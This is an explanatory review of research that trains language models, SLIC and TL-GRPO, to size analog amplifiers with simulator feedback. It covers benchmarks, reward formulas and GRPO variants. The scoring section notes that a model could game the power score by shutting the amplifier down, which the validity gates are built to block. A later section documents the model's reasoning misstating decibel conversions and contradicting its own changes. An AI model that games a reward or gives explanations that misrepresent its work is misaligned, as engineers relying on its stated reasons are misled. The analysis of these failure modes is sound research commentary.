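score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M)^(1/M)

M is the number of specifications. A design that fails one of them badly enough therefore scores zero overall. For a property that must be at least s, p is 1 if the measured value v reaches s and 0 if v is below s − τ, where τ is a tolerance. Between these limits,

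p = ((v − (s − τ)) / τ)²

Li and colleagues include one of the trained model's attempts at designing an amplifier with 19 adjustable widths. The bandwidth specification here is the frequency at which the gain falls to one.

| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (dB) | 64.6 | 68.5 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 70.4 | over 79.1 |
| Frequency at a gain of one (kHz) | 23 | 94 | 167 | 178 | 200 | over 590 |
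| Power (µW) | 6.3 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 11.6 | under 17.8 |
| Phase margin (degrees) | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 | over 71.0 |
| Score | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1 |

The published scores match a tolerance of 90 percent of the target. In turn 4, that tolerance gives p = 0.77 for the gain and 0.07 for the frequency. Power and phase margin meet their targets, so p = 1 for each, and the score is (0.77 × 0.07 × 1 × 1)^(1/4) = 0.48. Turn 5 scored 0.52, and the attempt ended without an acceptable design.

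An amplifier can therefore score about 0.5 and still be far from its targets. In turn 4, the frequency is only a third of the required value. The gain looks closer because the formula uses decibels, but as a ratio it is 36 percent of the target.

The model's written analysis has weaknesses too. By turn 5, four important transistors had reached the maximum width of 9 micrometers, but the model still recommended widening them.

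#### Familiar and unfamiliar circuits

Li and colleagues used 12 circuits. They trained the model on eight, including amplifiers, data converters and a voltage regulator, and tested it on the same eight with new starting values and targets. They kept the other four, all operational amplifiers, out of training. The table shows average scores, and gives only the best result for models that the researchers tried in several ways.

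| Method | Eight training circuits | Four unseen amplifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B with TL-GRPO | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 30B with GRPO on whole attempts | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 30B with GRPO on single turns | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimization | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 30B before training | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The model trained with TL-GRPO performed almost perfectly on the circuits used in its training, and comparing individual turns worked better than comparing whole attempts. The comparison with Bayesian optimization is less informative, because Bayesian optimization was also limited to five simulations, far fewer than it usually needs.

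The evidence for transfer to new circuits is weak. Most of TL-GRPO's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 comes from one amplifier, on which TL-GRPO scored 0.58. On the other three, TL-GRPO averaged 0.28 and DeepSeek 0.27. The four amplifiers have similar netlists and the same number of adjustable values, and differ mainly in their manufacturing process, so the test covers little more than one unfamiliar topology.

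Before SLIC, TL-GRPO had shown that a language model can learn sizing from repeated simulator feedback. But its model was more than seven times the size of SLIC's, and the best results on complete design tasks came from closed models. None of the systems described here combined a model small enough for a laptop, training on repeated simulator feedback, and testing on several topologies absent from training.

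## SLIC's practice tasks and its lessons from a larger model

SLIC trains Qwen3.5-4B in two stages. The model first learns to imitate DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has about 190 times as many parameters, and then goes through reinforcement learning. Both stages need amplifiers with starting sizes and targets, but public data of this kind is scarce.

### The benchmark

Open datasets of analog circuits often cover only operational amplifiers and contain no performance data, according to *AnalogGenie* (2025). Its researchers had to draw 3,350 circuits from textbooks by hand to get a broader collection. Xu and colleagues instead adapted their amplifiers from GANA, another group's 2020 dataset for software that recognizes a circuit's functional parts from its netlist. They kept each circuit's main amplifier and the part that supplies its bias currents.

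A task combines one of the 41 topologies with a set of starting sizes and a target for each of the four specifications. Six topologies never appear in training.

| Topologies | Number | Adjustable values | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training, single-input | 16 | 4–22 | 3,027 | 384 |
| Used in training, differential-input | 19 | 10–36 | 3,605 | 456 |
| Held out, single-input | 2 | 18–22 | 0 | 80 |
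| Held out, differential-input | 4 | 14–40 | 0 | 160 |
| Total | 41 | 4–40 | 6,632 | 1,080 |

The 840 test tasks on training topologies are called *in-distribution*. They work out to 24 per topology, compared with about 190 training tasks. The other 240 work out to 40 per held-out topology.

Xu and colleagues call the single-input amplifiers "simple" and the differential-input ones "complex". A differential amplifier amplifies the difference between its two inputs, so a disturbance that affects both equally mostly cancels out. The labels don't measure difficulty, since a "simple" amplifier can have 22 adjustable values and a "complex" one as few as 10.

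About 70 percent of the starting circuits are valid, meaning they amplify the signal and have no large peak in their frequency response. For the other 30 percent, the model first has to get the circuit working. Xu and colleagues also built a harder set of tasks from the same topologies.

The benchmark covers a limited range of circuits. The 240 tasks in the held-out test involve only six unfamiliar circuits. *ALIGN* (2020), a paper on a system for automating layout, puts the number of widely used topologies for one class of amplifier alone at well over 100. AnalogGym, an earlier test suite, has only 30 topologies, but they include voltage references, regulators and phase-locked loops as well as amplifiers.

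The training simulations run on ngspice, an open-source program in the SPICE family. Channel lengths can range from 45 nanometers to 100 micrometers, although nine training topologies have lower limits on length. Widths can range from 45 nanometers to 500 micrometers, a factor of about 11,000.

### What the model reads

In each turn, the model receives a description of the circuit, the targets, the latest simulation results and a list of the values it may change. Xu and colleagues print much of this text for a 20-transistor amplifier.

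The circuit description resembles XML, a text format that uses named tags to mark the start and end of each piece of information. Every component has a short handle, such as @10, that stays the same from turn to turn. A SPICE netlist describes the same circuit but leaves many of the relationships that matter for sizing implicit. SLIC's ablations don't compare the XML-like format with a netlist, so it's unclear how much the format helps.

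The list of allowed changes contains some design knowledge. Its entry for transistor @10 identifies it as half of the input pair, matched with @30. These two transistors receive the two input signals and should be identical, so they share one width and one length, and the model can't unbalance the amplifier by resizing only one of them. In all, five pairs share dimensions this way, which reduces the number of adjustable values from 41 (a width and a length for each of the 20 transistors, plus one bias current) to 31.

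The simulation results include the four specifications and the sizes, voltages, currents, transconductance and operating region of individual transistors. In the printed example, the transistor that supplies current to the input pair has 216 millivolts between drain and source but needs 315 to be in saturation, so the results list it as in triode. A black-box optimizer such as TuRBO gets no such indication of what is wrong.

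The text also includes the changes and results from the previous turn, but nothing older and none of the model's earlier reasoning. This keeps the text short, but the model could repeat a change that failed several turns ago.

### What the model writes

The model's reply starts with its reasoning and ends with a list of changes. Each change specifies a component, one of its values, a direction and a percentage. For example, "increase @27 l_MM4 50%" multiplies a transistor's length by 1.5. A reply can contain any number of changes, and Xu and colleagues print one reply with 22.

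Percentage changes work for transistors of very different sizes. The widths in the printed amplifier range from 76 nanometers to 175 micrometers. Setting a width to 10 micrometers would shrink the widest transistor to about a seventeenth of its width and make the narrowest about 130 times as wide, while a 50 percent increase is a moderate change for both.

The formulas for the single-transistor amplifier point to another advantage. If the width and current stay the same, a 50 percent increase in length raises the gain by 22 percent and lowers the bandwidth by 33 percent, whether the initial length is 1 micrometer or 10. A model that learns this effect on one circuit can apply it to another with different dimensions. The rule is only approximate for real transistors and fails when a transistor leaves saturation, but a rule about absolute sizes would transfer even less well.

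In this format, an increase of 50 percent followed by a decrease of 50 percent leaves a value at 75 percent of where it started. Xu and colleagues also cap each change at 500 percent, so an increase can multiply a value by at most six. A decrease of 99 percent divides the value by 100, so reversing it takes three increases.

TL-GRPO's model proposes a complete design at each turn, whereas SLIC's model makes relative changes to its current design. Each of SLIC's turns therefore depends on the one before, and the model has to repair any damage it has done.

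A program puts the proposed changes through four validity checks:

1. **Format.** The change must follow the required pattern.
2. **Allowed values.** The component and the value must be on the list for that circuit.
3. **Range.** The new size must stay within the limits. Doubling a width of 300 micrometers would fail because the maximum is 500.
4. **Simulation.** The simulator must reach a solution and return finite measurements.

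The first three checks run before the simulation, so a change that fails one uses no simulator time. A reply can pass all four checks and still produce a circuit that doesn't amplify.

### Making examples without labeled data

To learn by imitation, the model needs examples of changes that bring a circuit closer to a target. Suitable targets are hard to choose in advance because the specifications conflict. A random combination of gain, power, bandwidth and phase margin may be impossible for a given topology, and finding out would require an extensive search.

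Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the target after a model has worked on the circuit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash works on it for several turns with the simulator but no explicit target. The researchers then use the best performance it reached as the task's target. This target is achievable because the simulator has already measured a design that meets it.

This kind of relabeling comes from reinforcement learning. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so a learner can treat the attempt as a successful example for a different goal.

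The first test of the idea was a simple puzzle. The program starts with a string of zeros and ones and flips one digit at a time until the string matches a target. The only feedback is whether the whole string matches. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible strings, so a program that explores at random will almost never reach the target. An ordinary reinforcement learning method solved the puzzle only for strings of up to 13 digits. When it also learned from past attempts relabeled as if the strings it reached had been the targets, it solved the puzzle for strings of up to 50 digits.

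Relabeling works because the goal affects which actions the program takes but not what those actions do. Likewise, a circuit simulator returns the same performance for the same sizes whatever the target is. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the original goal alongside the new ones and used both for reinforcement learning, whereas SLIC's examples have no original target and the small model learns from them by imitation.

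#### A small example

Suppose DeepSeek makes four sets of changes to an amplifier. The numbers in this example are invented, and they are tidier than real results because the specifications improve together.

| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (dB) | 20 | 28 | −5 | 36 | 33 |
| Power (µW) | 400 | 350 | 40 | 300 | 320 |
| Bandwidth (MHz) | 0.9 | 1.1 | not measurable | 1.5 | 1.4 |
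| Phase margin (degrees) | 20 | 35 | unavailable | 60 | 58 |

Turn 3 produced the best design, so the target becomes a gain of at least 36 dB, power of at most 300 microwatts, bandwidth of at least 1.5 MHz, and a phase margin in an accepted range such as 30 to 90 degrees. All four numbers have to come from the same design. Combining the 40 microwatts of turn 2 with the gain of turn 3 could create an impossible target, since the turn 2 circuit used so little power only because it had stopped working.

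The researchers then keep only the turns that are valid and improve performance. They drop turn 2 because the circuit no longer amplifies, and turn 4 because it made the design worse. Turns 1 and 3 qualify, and turn 3 is especially useful because it shows how to recover from a broken design. Each of these two turns becomes an example, made up of what the model would read at the start of the turn and the reply it should imitate.

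The filter matters because DeepSeek's changes were not made to reach the target that the researchers later assigned. Some may have led away from that target, and without the filter the small model would also learn to imitate the changes that did.

### Learning by imitation

DeepSeek's attempts produced 6,981 examples from 1,568 episodes, an average of about 45 episodes per training topology and 4.5 examples per episode. Xu and colleagues used 6,233 examples for training and set aside 748 for testing. They kept all the examples from an episode in the same group because consecutive turns involve nearly the same circuit, and splitting an episode would have made the test too easy.

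Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the teacher's replies more likely. For each fragment of text in a reply, the training program calculates

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment the teacher actually wrote. If the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If the probability rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. Training reduces the average loss. The model went through the examples four times in batches of eight, which comes to about 3,100 adjustments.

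This calculation doesn't involve the simulator. If the model writes "decrease" where DeepSeek wrote "increase", the error counts no more than an unusual word in the reasoning, even though it reverses the change to the circuit.

Xu and colleagues measured the result with *Pass@1*, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt within a set number of turns. The table shows the percentages for a limit of eight turns.

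| | In-distribution tasks | Held-out topologies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after imitation | 26.5 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 26.7 |

The improvement on held-out topologies indicates that the model did more than memorize sizes for the circuits in its examples. But the comparison with the untrained model may overstate the benefit of imitation. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, ran without its extended reasoning mode because it otherwise failed to finish reasoning within 8,000 tokens (fragments of text). Some of the gain may come from learning to reason briefly and finish with a usable list of changes.

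The fine-tuned model solved 41 percent of the in-distribution tasks with single-input amplifiers. Its overall score implies that it solved only about 14 percent of those with differential-input amplifiers. DeepSeek also did worse on differential-input amplifiers, solving 24 percent of those tasks and 56 percent of the single-input ones.

The two larger models did not learn more from imitation. After the imitation stage, the older Qwen3-8B scored only 13.0 percent on in-distribution tasks. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 16.9 percent on held-out topologies, slightly below the 4-billion-parameter version.

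The fine-tuned model succeeded mainly when the starting design needed only minor adjustments. This may be partly due to how the researchers made the examples. Each target was a result DeepSeek had already reached, so no example showed how to beat DeepSeek's best result. The examples also start from designs that DeepSeek's changes produced. In a test, the small model continues from its own designs, and after a mistake it may have to work on a circuit unlike any in the examples.

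The model did much better when it could make many separate attempts at a task. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that it could already produce successful sequences of changes, even though a single attempt usually failed.

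## How a design is scored, followed on one amplifier

Reinforcement learning needs a single number to rank designs, but the simulator returns four measurements. The formula that combines them determines what the model learns. Xu and colleagues print a complete test run that includes both useless and successful designs, so it is a good example of how SLIC's formula works.

The run comes from SLIC-Random, one of three trained versions of the model. The circuit is the 20-transistor folded-cascode amplifier described above. It has a 1.2-volt supply, and its topology also appeared in training. A "tail" transistor below the input pair draws the pair's combined current, and two current sources feed the pair from the supply. The current the pair doesn't take flows through two output branches of stacked transistors. This stacking, called cascoding, raises the output resistance and therefore the gain.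 Nine of the 20 transistors belong to bias circuits.

| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (dB) | 25.0 | −21.9 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 68.4 | at least 61.7 |
| Power (µW) | 14,349 | 23 | 98 | 169 | 318 | at most 425.7 |
| Bandwidth (kHz) | 111 | not measurable | 15 | 37 | 172 | at least 43.1 |
| Phase margin (degrees) | −36 | unavailable | 42 | 52 | 56.4 | 30 to 90 |
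| Score | 0.36 | 0.00007 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.29 | |

The measurements are from Xu and colleagues, who don't give scores for this run, so the scores in the last row are a separate calculation using their training formula. In training, the program scores only the designs that result from the model's changes, so the starting design's score is only for comparison.

### Partial credit for the starting design

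Each specification first gets its own score between 0 and 1. For gain and bandwidth, which should be high, the formula is

score = measured / target

and for power, which should be low, it is

score = target / measured

Any result above 1 counts as 1, so extra bandwidth can't compensate for missing gain. Phase margin scores 1 inside the accepted window and 0 outside it. A design that amplifies but is unsuccessful receives the average of the four scores.

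The starting design gets 25.0 / 61.7 = 0.41 for gain and 425.7 / 14,349 = 0.03 for power. It gets 1 for bandwidth, the only target it meets, and 0 for phase margin, so its average is 0.36. TL-GRPO's geometric mean would give this design zero because its phase margin score is zero. With an average, the model can still learn from an improvement in one property while another remains far from its target.

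The formula measures gain in decibels, as TL-GRPO's does, so the starting design gets 41 percent of the credit for gain with only 1.5 percent of the required amplification. This helps learning because every doubling of the amplification adds the same amount to the score. Power isn't scored on a logarithmic scale. Halving the starting power would raise its score only from 0.03 to 0.06, so a model still far over the power budget gets little reward for reducing power.

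The simulator's data on individual transistors show what was wrong with the starting design. Each current source delivered about 436 microamperes, but the input pair took nearly all of it, and only 22 nanoamperes reached the measured output branch. The amplifier itself drew about 0.87 milliamperes of the circuit's 12, so the bias circuits consumed about 93 percent of the power.

### Turn 1: low power in a circuit that doesn't amplify

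The model's first reply made 22 changes. It cut the reference current, which sets the bias currents, by 95 percent, and made the three transistors in one bias circuit 95 to 98 percent narrower. In the starved output branches, it made the cascode transistors six times as wide and cut their lengths by 99 percent.

These changes addressed real problems but went much too far. Power fell from 14,349 microwatts to 23, which is about a twentieth of the budget, and the gain fell to −21.9 dB. On power alone, this design would get a perfect score. If the formula counted that score, the model could learn to meet the power target by shutting amplifiers down.

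SLIC prevents this with two rules that Xu and colleagues call domain-validity gates:

- If the gain is not above 0 dB, the design gets no credit for power, bandwidth or phase margin.
- If the peaking exceeds 6 dB, the design gets no credit for gain, bandwidth or phase margin.

Peaking means that the amplifier boosts some frequencies much more than others, and 6 dB is about a factor of two. A strong peak distorts the signal and can also make the measured bandwidth misleadingly high. The design still gets credit for power in this case because power depends on the steady currents, which the simulator can measure without a signal. A circuit that amplifies but has a large peak can therefore score at most 0.25. The folded-cascode amplifier's peaking was 0.0 dB in every measurement included in the run.

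Designs with a gain below 0 dB have their own formula:

score = 10^((gain − target) / 20)

This is the circuit's actual amplification divided by the required amplification, without the generous decibel scale. After turn 1, it gives 10^((−21.9 − 61.7) / 20), or about 0.00007. The formula still ranks bad designs, so a circuit with a gain of −10 dB would score about four times as much. Such differences can matter even when every candidate fails, because training compares candidates with one another. If there are no usable measurements, for example because the simulation failed, the formula gives −0.1.

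The first gate is weak because it opens completely once the gain exceeds 0 dB. A circuit with a gain of 6 dB, which only doubles the signal, would score (6 / 61.7 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.77 if it met the other three targets. That is close to the score after turn 2, when the gain was well above its target. For a harder set of tasks, Xu and colleagues added a stricter gate that withholds credit for easier specifications until the gain is high enough.

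### Turns 2 and 3: one target missing

In turn 2, the model made 23 changes. It lengthened the current sources that feed the input pair to five times their previous length, quadrupled the width of the tail transistor and widened the cascode transistors again. The gain rose by 97.5 dB to 75.6 dB, and gain, power and phase margin all met their targets. Only bandwidth was too low, at 15 kHz instead of the required 43.1 kHz. The score is (1 + 1 + 15 / 43.1 + 1) / 4 = 0.84.

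The tail transistor in this design was also wrongly biased. It had 6 millivolts between drain and source but needed 82 to be in saturation, so it was in triode. A tail transistor in triode doesn't hold its current steady, which usually makes a differential amplifier worse at rejecting disturbances that affect both inputs. None of SLIC's four specifications measures this rejection, so the score doesn't include it. The reasoning printed for the later turns doesn't mention the tail transistor, and the changes in turn 4 don't include it.

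Turn 3 traded surplus output resistance for bandwidth. The model shortened the input transistors from 1 micrometer to 300 nanometers and the current sources above them from 1 micrometer to 400 nanometers. It also shortened the current sources at the bottom of the output branches from 11.3 to 2.3 micrometers. The bandwidth rose to 37 kHz, and the other three specifications stayed within their targets:

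- **Gain:** 75.9 dB exceeds 61.7, so the score is 1.
- **Power:** 169 microwatts is below 425.7, so the score is 1.
- **Bandwidth:** 37 / 43.1 = 0.858.
- **Phase margin:** 52 degrees is between 30 and 90, so the score is 1.

The total is (1 + 1 + 0.858 + 1) / 4 = 0.96.

SLIC accepts a design whose measurements all come within 5 percent of their targets. For this task, that means a gain of at least 58.6 dB, power of at most 447 microwatts, bandwidth of at least 40.9 kHz and a phase margin between 28.5 and 91.5 degrees. The turn 3 design misses only the bandwidth limit. Because gain is measured in decibels, the 5 percent tolerance allows a much larger drop in actual amplification. A gain of 58.6 dB multiplies the signal by about 850, which is 30 percent less than the target requires.

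The formula caps the score of every unsuccessful design just below 1, so a near miss can never score as high as a success. The cap hardly matters when the tolerance is 5 percent, because a design that misses even one target by slightly more than that would score at most about 0.99 without it.

### Turn 4: extra credit for a successful design

Before the last turn, the design needed 17 percent more bandwidth. The model shortened the input transistors by another 50 percent and the other transistors in the signal path by 25 to 55 percent, and raised the reference current by 15 percent. Bandwidth rose to 172 kHz, about four times the target. The gain fell by 7.5 dB but stayed high enough, and the design met all four targets without using the tolerance.

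A successful design gets 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for its *slack*, the distance by which it beats its targets. For gain and bandwidth,

slack = (measured − target) / target

For power, the numerator is target − measured. The formula converts each slack to a value between 0 and 1:

z = (slack + 0.05) / 1.05

Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. Adding 0.05 means that z is zero for a design at the very edge of the tolerance, so designs that succeed only because of the tolerance still get different scores. For phase margin, z measures how close the design is to the middle of the window, here 60 degrees:

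z = 1 − |phase margin − 60| / 31.5

The 31.5 is half the width of the window, 30 degrees, plus 5 percent. The final design scores as follows:

| | Measured | Slack | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 68.4 dB | 0.109 | 0.151 |
| Power | 318 µW | 0.253 | 0.289 |
| Bandwidth | 172 kHz | 2.991 | 1 |
| Phase margin | 56.4° | 3.6° from the middle | 0.886 |

The average of the four z values is (0.151 + 0.289 + 1 + 0.886) / 4 = 0.581, so the total is 1 + 0.5 × 0.581 = 1.29.

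The bonus makes the step from failure to success much larger. If turn 3 had produced a bandwidth of 40.9 kHz, just below the limit, with everything else unchanged, the score would have been 0.99. At 41.0 kHz it would have been 1.20, because the surplus gain and the low power would then count.

The bonus is mainly meant to distinguish between successful designs. If every success scored exactly 1, training would not favor any candidate in a group where all succeeded. Xu and colleagues also want the model to leave a margin, so that a design still works if its performance gets slightly worse.

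Some margins are much easier to earn than others. A design gets full credit for bandwidth at twice the requirement, but full credit for gain would take 123.4 dB, an amplification of about 1.5 million, and full credit for power would require a circuit that uses none. The formula can therefore favor designs that an engineer would not. If turn 4 had reached exactly 43.1 kHz and kept the other measurements from turn 3, it would have scored 1.21 and used 169 microwatts. The actual turn 4 design scores 1.29 but uses 318 microwatts. For a battery-powered device, the lower-power design might well be better.

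### How much the gates, bonus and tolerance contribute

Xu and colleagues trained versions of SLIC-Random without each of these features. The table shows Pass@1 within eight turns, in percent. The test was the same for all versions, including the gates and the 5 percent tolerance, so the differences come from what the models learned.

| Feature of the training score | In-distribution, without | In-distribution, with | Held-out, without | Held-out, with |
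|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 82.8 | 87.1 | 63.6 | 70.6 |
| Bonus for slack | 76.4 | 84.9 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| 5 percent tolerance | 81.7 | 87.1 | 60.1 | 70.6 |

Removing the gates lowered the success rate by 4.3 percentage points on in-distribution tasks and 7.0 on held-out topologies. Nearly all of the held-out drop came from the differential-input amplifiers, where the success rate fell from 82.5 to 72.3 percent, while on the single-input ones it barely changed, from 46.7 to 46.2 percent. Xu and colleagues interpret the overall result as support for getting a circuit to work before improving it, as happened in the folded-cascode run.

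The bonus added 8.5 points on in-distribution tasks and 12.1 on held-out topologies. This comparison used dynamic filtering, which skips groups of candidates whose scores give the model nothing to learn from during training. The main version of SLIC-Random uses the bonus without filtering, so it's unclear how many of its 87.1 points depend on the bonus.

Training with zero tolerance lowered performance by 5.4 points on in-distribution tasks and 10.5 on held-out topologies. The model trained with tolerance also did better when the test required designs to meet the targets exactly, which suggests it hadn't simply learned to aim for the looser limits. Xu and colleagues suggest that strict limits put too much weight on tiny misses, and that looser ones make high scores easier to reach early in training. The bonus still rewards the model for going beyond the looser limit.

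All three features helped more on held-out topologies than on familiar ones. The effect sizes are less certain than they may appear in the table, because the statistical analysis covers variation between test tasks but not between training runs, which could give somewhat different figures even with the same settings.

### Errors in the written reasoning

The score depends only on the resulting circuit, so a reply can contain false statements and still get full credit. This happened in the folded-cascode run, where the model's reply after turn 1 gave the amplifier's gain as "−21.9 dB (magnitude only 0.219x)". The correct magnitude is 10^(−21.9/20), or about 0.08.

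Xu and colleagues print a second run, on a held-out current-mirror amplifier, with the same kind of error. The model converted −123.2 dB to "0.123 dB" and, one turn later, −118.4 dB to 0.118. The second figure is about 100,000 times too high. The paper prints only three replies to circuits with negative gain, and all three contain this error. Each time, the model seems to have put the first digits of the decibel value after a decimal point instead of calculating anything.

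The mistake did no visible harm. Whether the output signal is 22 percent or 8 percent of the input, the circuit isn't amplifying, and the reply was right that the circuit needed positive gain first. The error also couldn't carry over to later turns, because the model's input doesn't include its earlier reasoning.

Other statements conflict with the changes that follow them. In turn 1, the stated goal was a higher transconductance in the input pair, but the changes reduced the width-to-length ratio of those transistors to a tenth, which lowers the transconductance at a given current. In turn 2, the stated goal was a stronger input pair, but the model doubled both the width and the length, which left the ratio unchanged.

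The diagnosis in turn 2, that the current sources were too strong and the tail and input pair too weak, also had little evidence behind it. It may have been right, but the simulator feedback printed after the failed design listed only sizes for the transistors, not voltages, currents or operating regions.

Turn 3 is a better example because the measurements agree with the explanation in the reply. The explanation was that high output resistance caused the low bandwidth, and the proposed fix was shorter transistors. The input pair's transconductance rose from 63.6 to 160 microsiemens, a factor of 2.5, while the gain hardly changed. Since gain is transconductance times output resistance, the resistance must have fallen to about 41 percent of its previous value. With the same capacitance, the bandwidth should have grown by a factor of about 2.4, which is close to the measured factor of 2.5.

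Xu and colleagues write that language models let designers see proposed decisions that can be "understood, inspected, and refined" instead of accepting the output of a black box. This is true of the changes themselves. An engineer can understand "Decrease iref 95%" and either reject it or check its effect in the simulator. But AutoCkt's changes were also readable, so SLIC's advance would have to be the reasons it gives, and the two printed runs show that an engineer can't take those on trust. Xu and colleagues hope students could learn by following such a model's proposed changes, but the errors would be a bigger problem for them, because a student who trusted these replies would learn to convert decibels incorrectly.

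Research on other tasks has found similar gaps between what models write and what makes them succeed. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that models often reached correct solutions through invalid reasoning, and that training on corrupted reasoning worked about as well as training on correct reasoning, or better. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the written steps help produce the answer but do not faithfully explain the computation behind it. SLIC's reasoning could likewise help the model even where it misleads a reader. None of the ablations removes the reasoning, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

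The model first learned to write this way by imitating DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Reasoning that makes good training material isn't necessarily easy to follow. *Position* (2025) describes a comparison in which smaller models became more accurate by learning from the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1, an earlier model, but people rated that reasoning the least interpretable.

Reinforcement learning doesn't correct the problem, because it adjusts the reasoning and the changes in a reply according to the same result. If a reply contains a wrong conversion but leads to a good circuit, training makes the wrong conversion more likely along with the changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point, and describes a test in which a second model predicts the answer from the question and the written reasoning. A similar test for SLIC could hide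 the list of changes and have an engineer or another model predict them from the reasoning. The reasoning about the input pair in turn 2 would probably fail this test.

Training can also reward the reasoning directly. *FaithRL* (2026) favors steps that the evidence supports and discourages unsupported ones, even if they lead to a correct answer. The share of supported steps rose by 31.1 percent on familiar kinds of tasks and by 6.5 percent on unfamiliar ones. Some of SLIC's errors would be easy to catch this way, because a program can check a decibel conversion with one line of arithmetic.

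## How the model learns from its own attempts

After learning from DeepSeek's examples, SLIC's model solves about a quarter of the in-distribution tasks. Reinforcement learning raises this to 87.1 percent in SLIC-Random. In this stage, the model writes several alternative replies without a teacher to imitate. The simulator tests the resulting circuits, and training makes the better replies more likely.

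### GRPO

A score of 0.8 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so training needs something to compare each score with. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the score and favors attempts that score higher than predicted. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the average. It needs no second network, which saves a lot of computation, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per task, because it relies entirely on how each attempt compares with the others.

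The advantage formula is the one given above for TL-GRPO, A = (R − mean) / standard deviation, except that R is the score of a complete attempt instead of a single proposal.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lower it for the others. To keep these adjustments small, GRPO uses a clipped objective, which it shares with PPO. For each fragment of text, SLIC's version is

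objective = min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

Here ρ is the fragment's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ρ above 1.28 with 1.28. Training adjusts the model to maximize the average of this quantity.

Suppose the model wrote "decrease" with a probability of 0.20 and the attempt has a positive advantage. Raising the probability increases the objective only up to 0.256, which is 1.28 times the original. With a negative advantage, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.16. These limits matter because SLIC adjusts the model about four times with each set of replies. After each adjustment, the model has moved slightly further from the version that wrote the replies, so they are a less reliable guide to what it would do now.

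The upper limit was originally as tight as the lower one. *DAPO* (2025) separated the two, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the looser upper limit as a way to encourage exploration by letting unlikely text become likely sooner. A fragment that starts at a probability of 0.01 passes 0.5 after 16 steps if it rises by 28 percent at every step, and after 22 steps if it rises by 20 percent. GRPO often also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but Xu and colleagues turn this penalty off.

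### One score for several turns

GRPO was well suited to mathematics problems, where the model writes one answer and gets one score. A sizing attempt has up to eight turns, and ordinary GRPO gives all of them the same advantage.

In the folded-cascode run, the first reply broke the amplifier, but the final design scored 1.29. Suppose this had happened in training, in a group with an average final score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. All four replies would have received an advantage of +1.3, so training would have made the harmful first reply more likely. Similarly, a good early change loses credit when a later one ruins the circuit. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

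Adding up the scores of all the turns doesn't solve the problem, because every turn still gets the same total. It can also reward taking more turns. The four designs in the folded-cascode run total 3.1, while an attempt that scored 0.9 on each of eight turns without succeeding would total 7.2.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of credit assignment on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer trivia questions in two turns, a search followed by an answer. Before training, the model answered about 5 percent of questions correctly. After training that scored only the final answer, it made no successful searches and got no questions right. When the total score also included points for useful searches, accuracy reached 33 percent. When the search and the answer were credited separately, it reached 50 percent.

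Xu and colleagues also found training unstable when they scored only the final circuit. But training this way was stable in an earlier version of their experiments, which used an older 7-billion-parameter model and no bandwidth target. On held-out topologies, that model solved 55.4 percent of the tasks within eight turns, up from 33.9 percent after imitation alone. So a model can learn something about sizing from a shared score, at least when there are fewer specifications to meet.

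### Groups with equal scores

GRPO has another weakness, which also affects single-turn tasks. If all the attempts in a group get the same score, none is better or worse than average, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, and the computation used on it is wasted.

Groups in which every attempt gets the same score are common when the score only records success or failure. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 66 percent of the time. At a 95 percent chance, all eight succeed equally often. *DAPO* discards such groups and generates more until the batch is full.

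Dynamic filtering, which skips groups of attempts that all receive the same score, is less necessary in SLIC because the scores are graded. Two failed designs rarely miss their targets by exactly the same amount, and the bonus for exceeding the targets separates the scores of successful designs. The version of SLIC-Random with dynamic filtering did slightly worse than the main version.

### Reward-Guided Rollout Steering

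SLIC's answer to the credit assignment problem is to compare replies to the same situation. Xu and colleagues call the procedure Reward-Guided Rollout Steering (RGRS). One turn of training works as follows:

1. The model reads the task, the current circuit, the latest measurements and the previous turn's changes, and writes eight different replies.
2. A program checks the proposed changes, and the simulator tests each set that passes.
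3. Each of the eight candidates gets a score and an advantage relative to the others.
4. The program picks one valid candidate to continue from. If none is valid, it picks one of the eight at random.
5. If the chosen design meets all the targets, the attempt ends. Otherwise, it becomes the current circuit for the next turn, up to a limit of eight turns.

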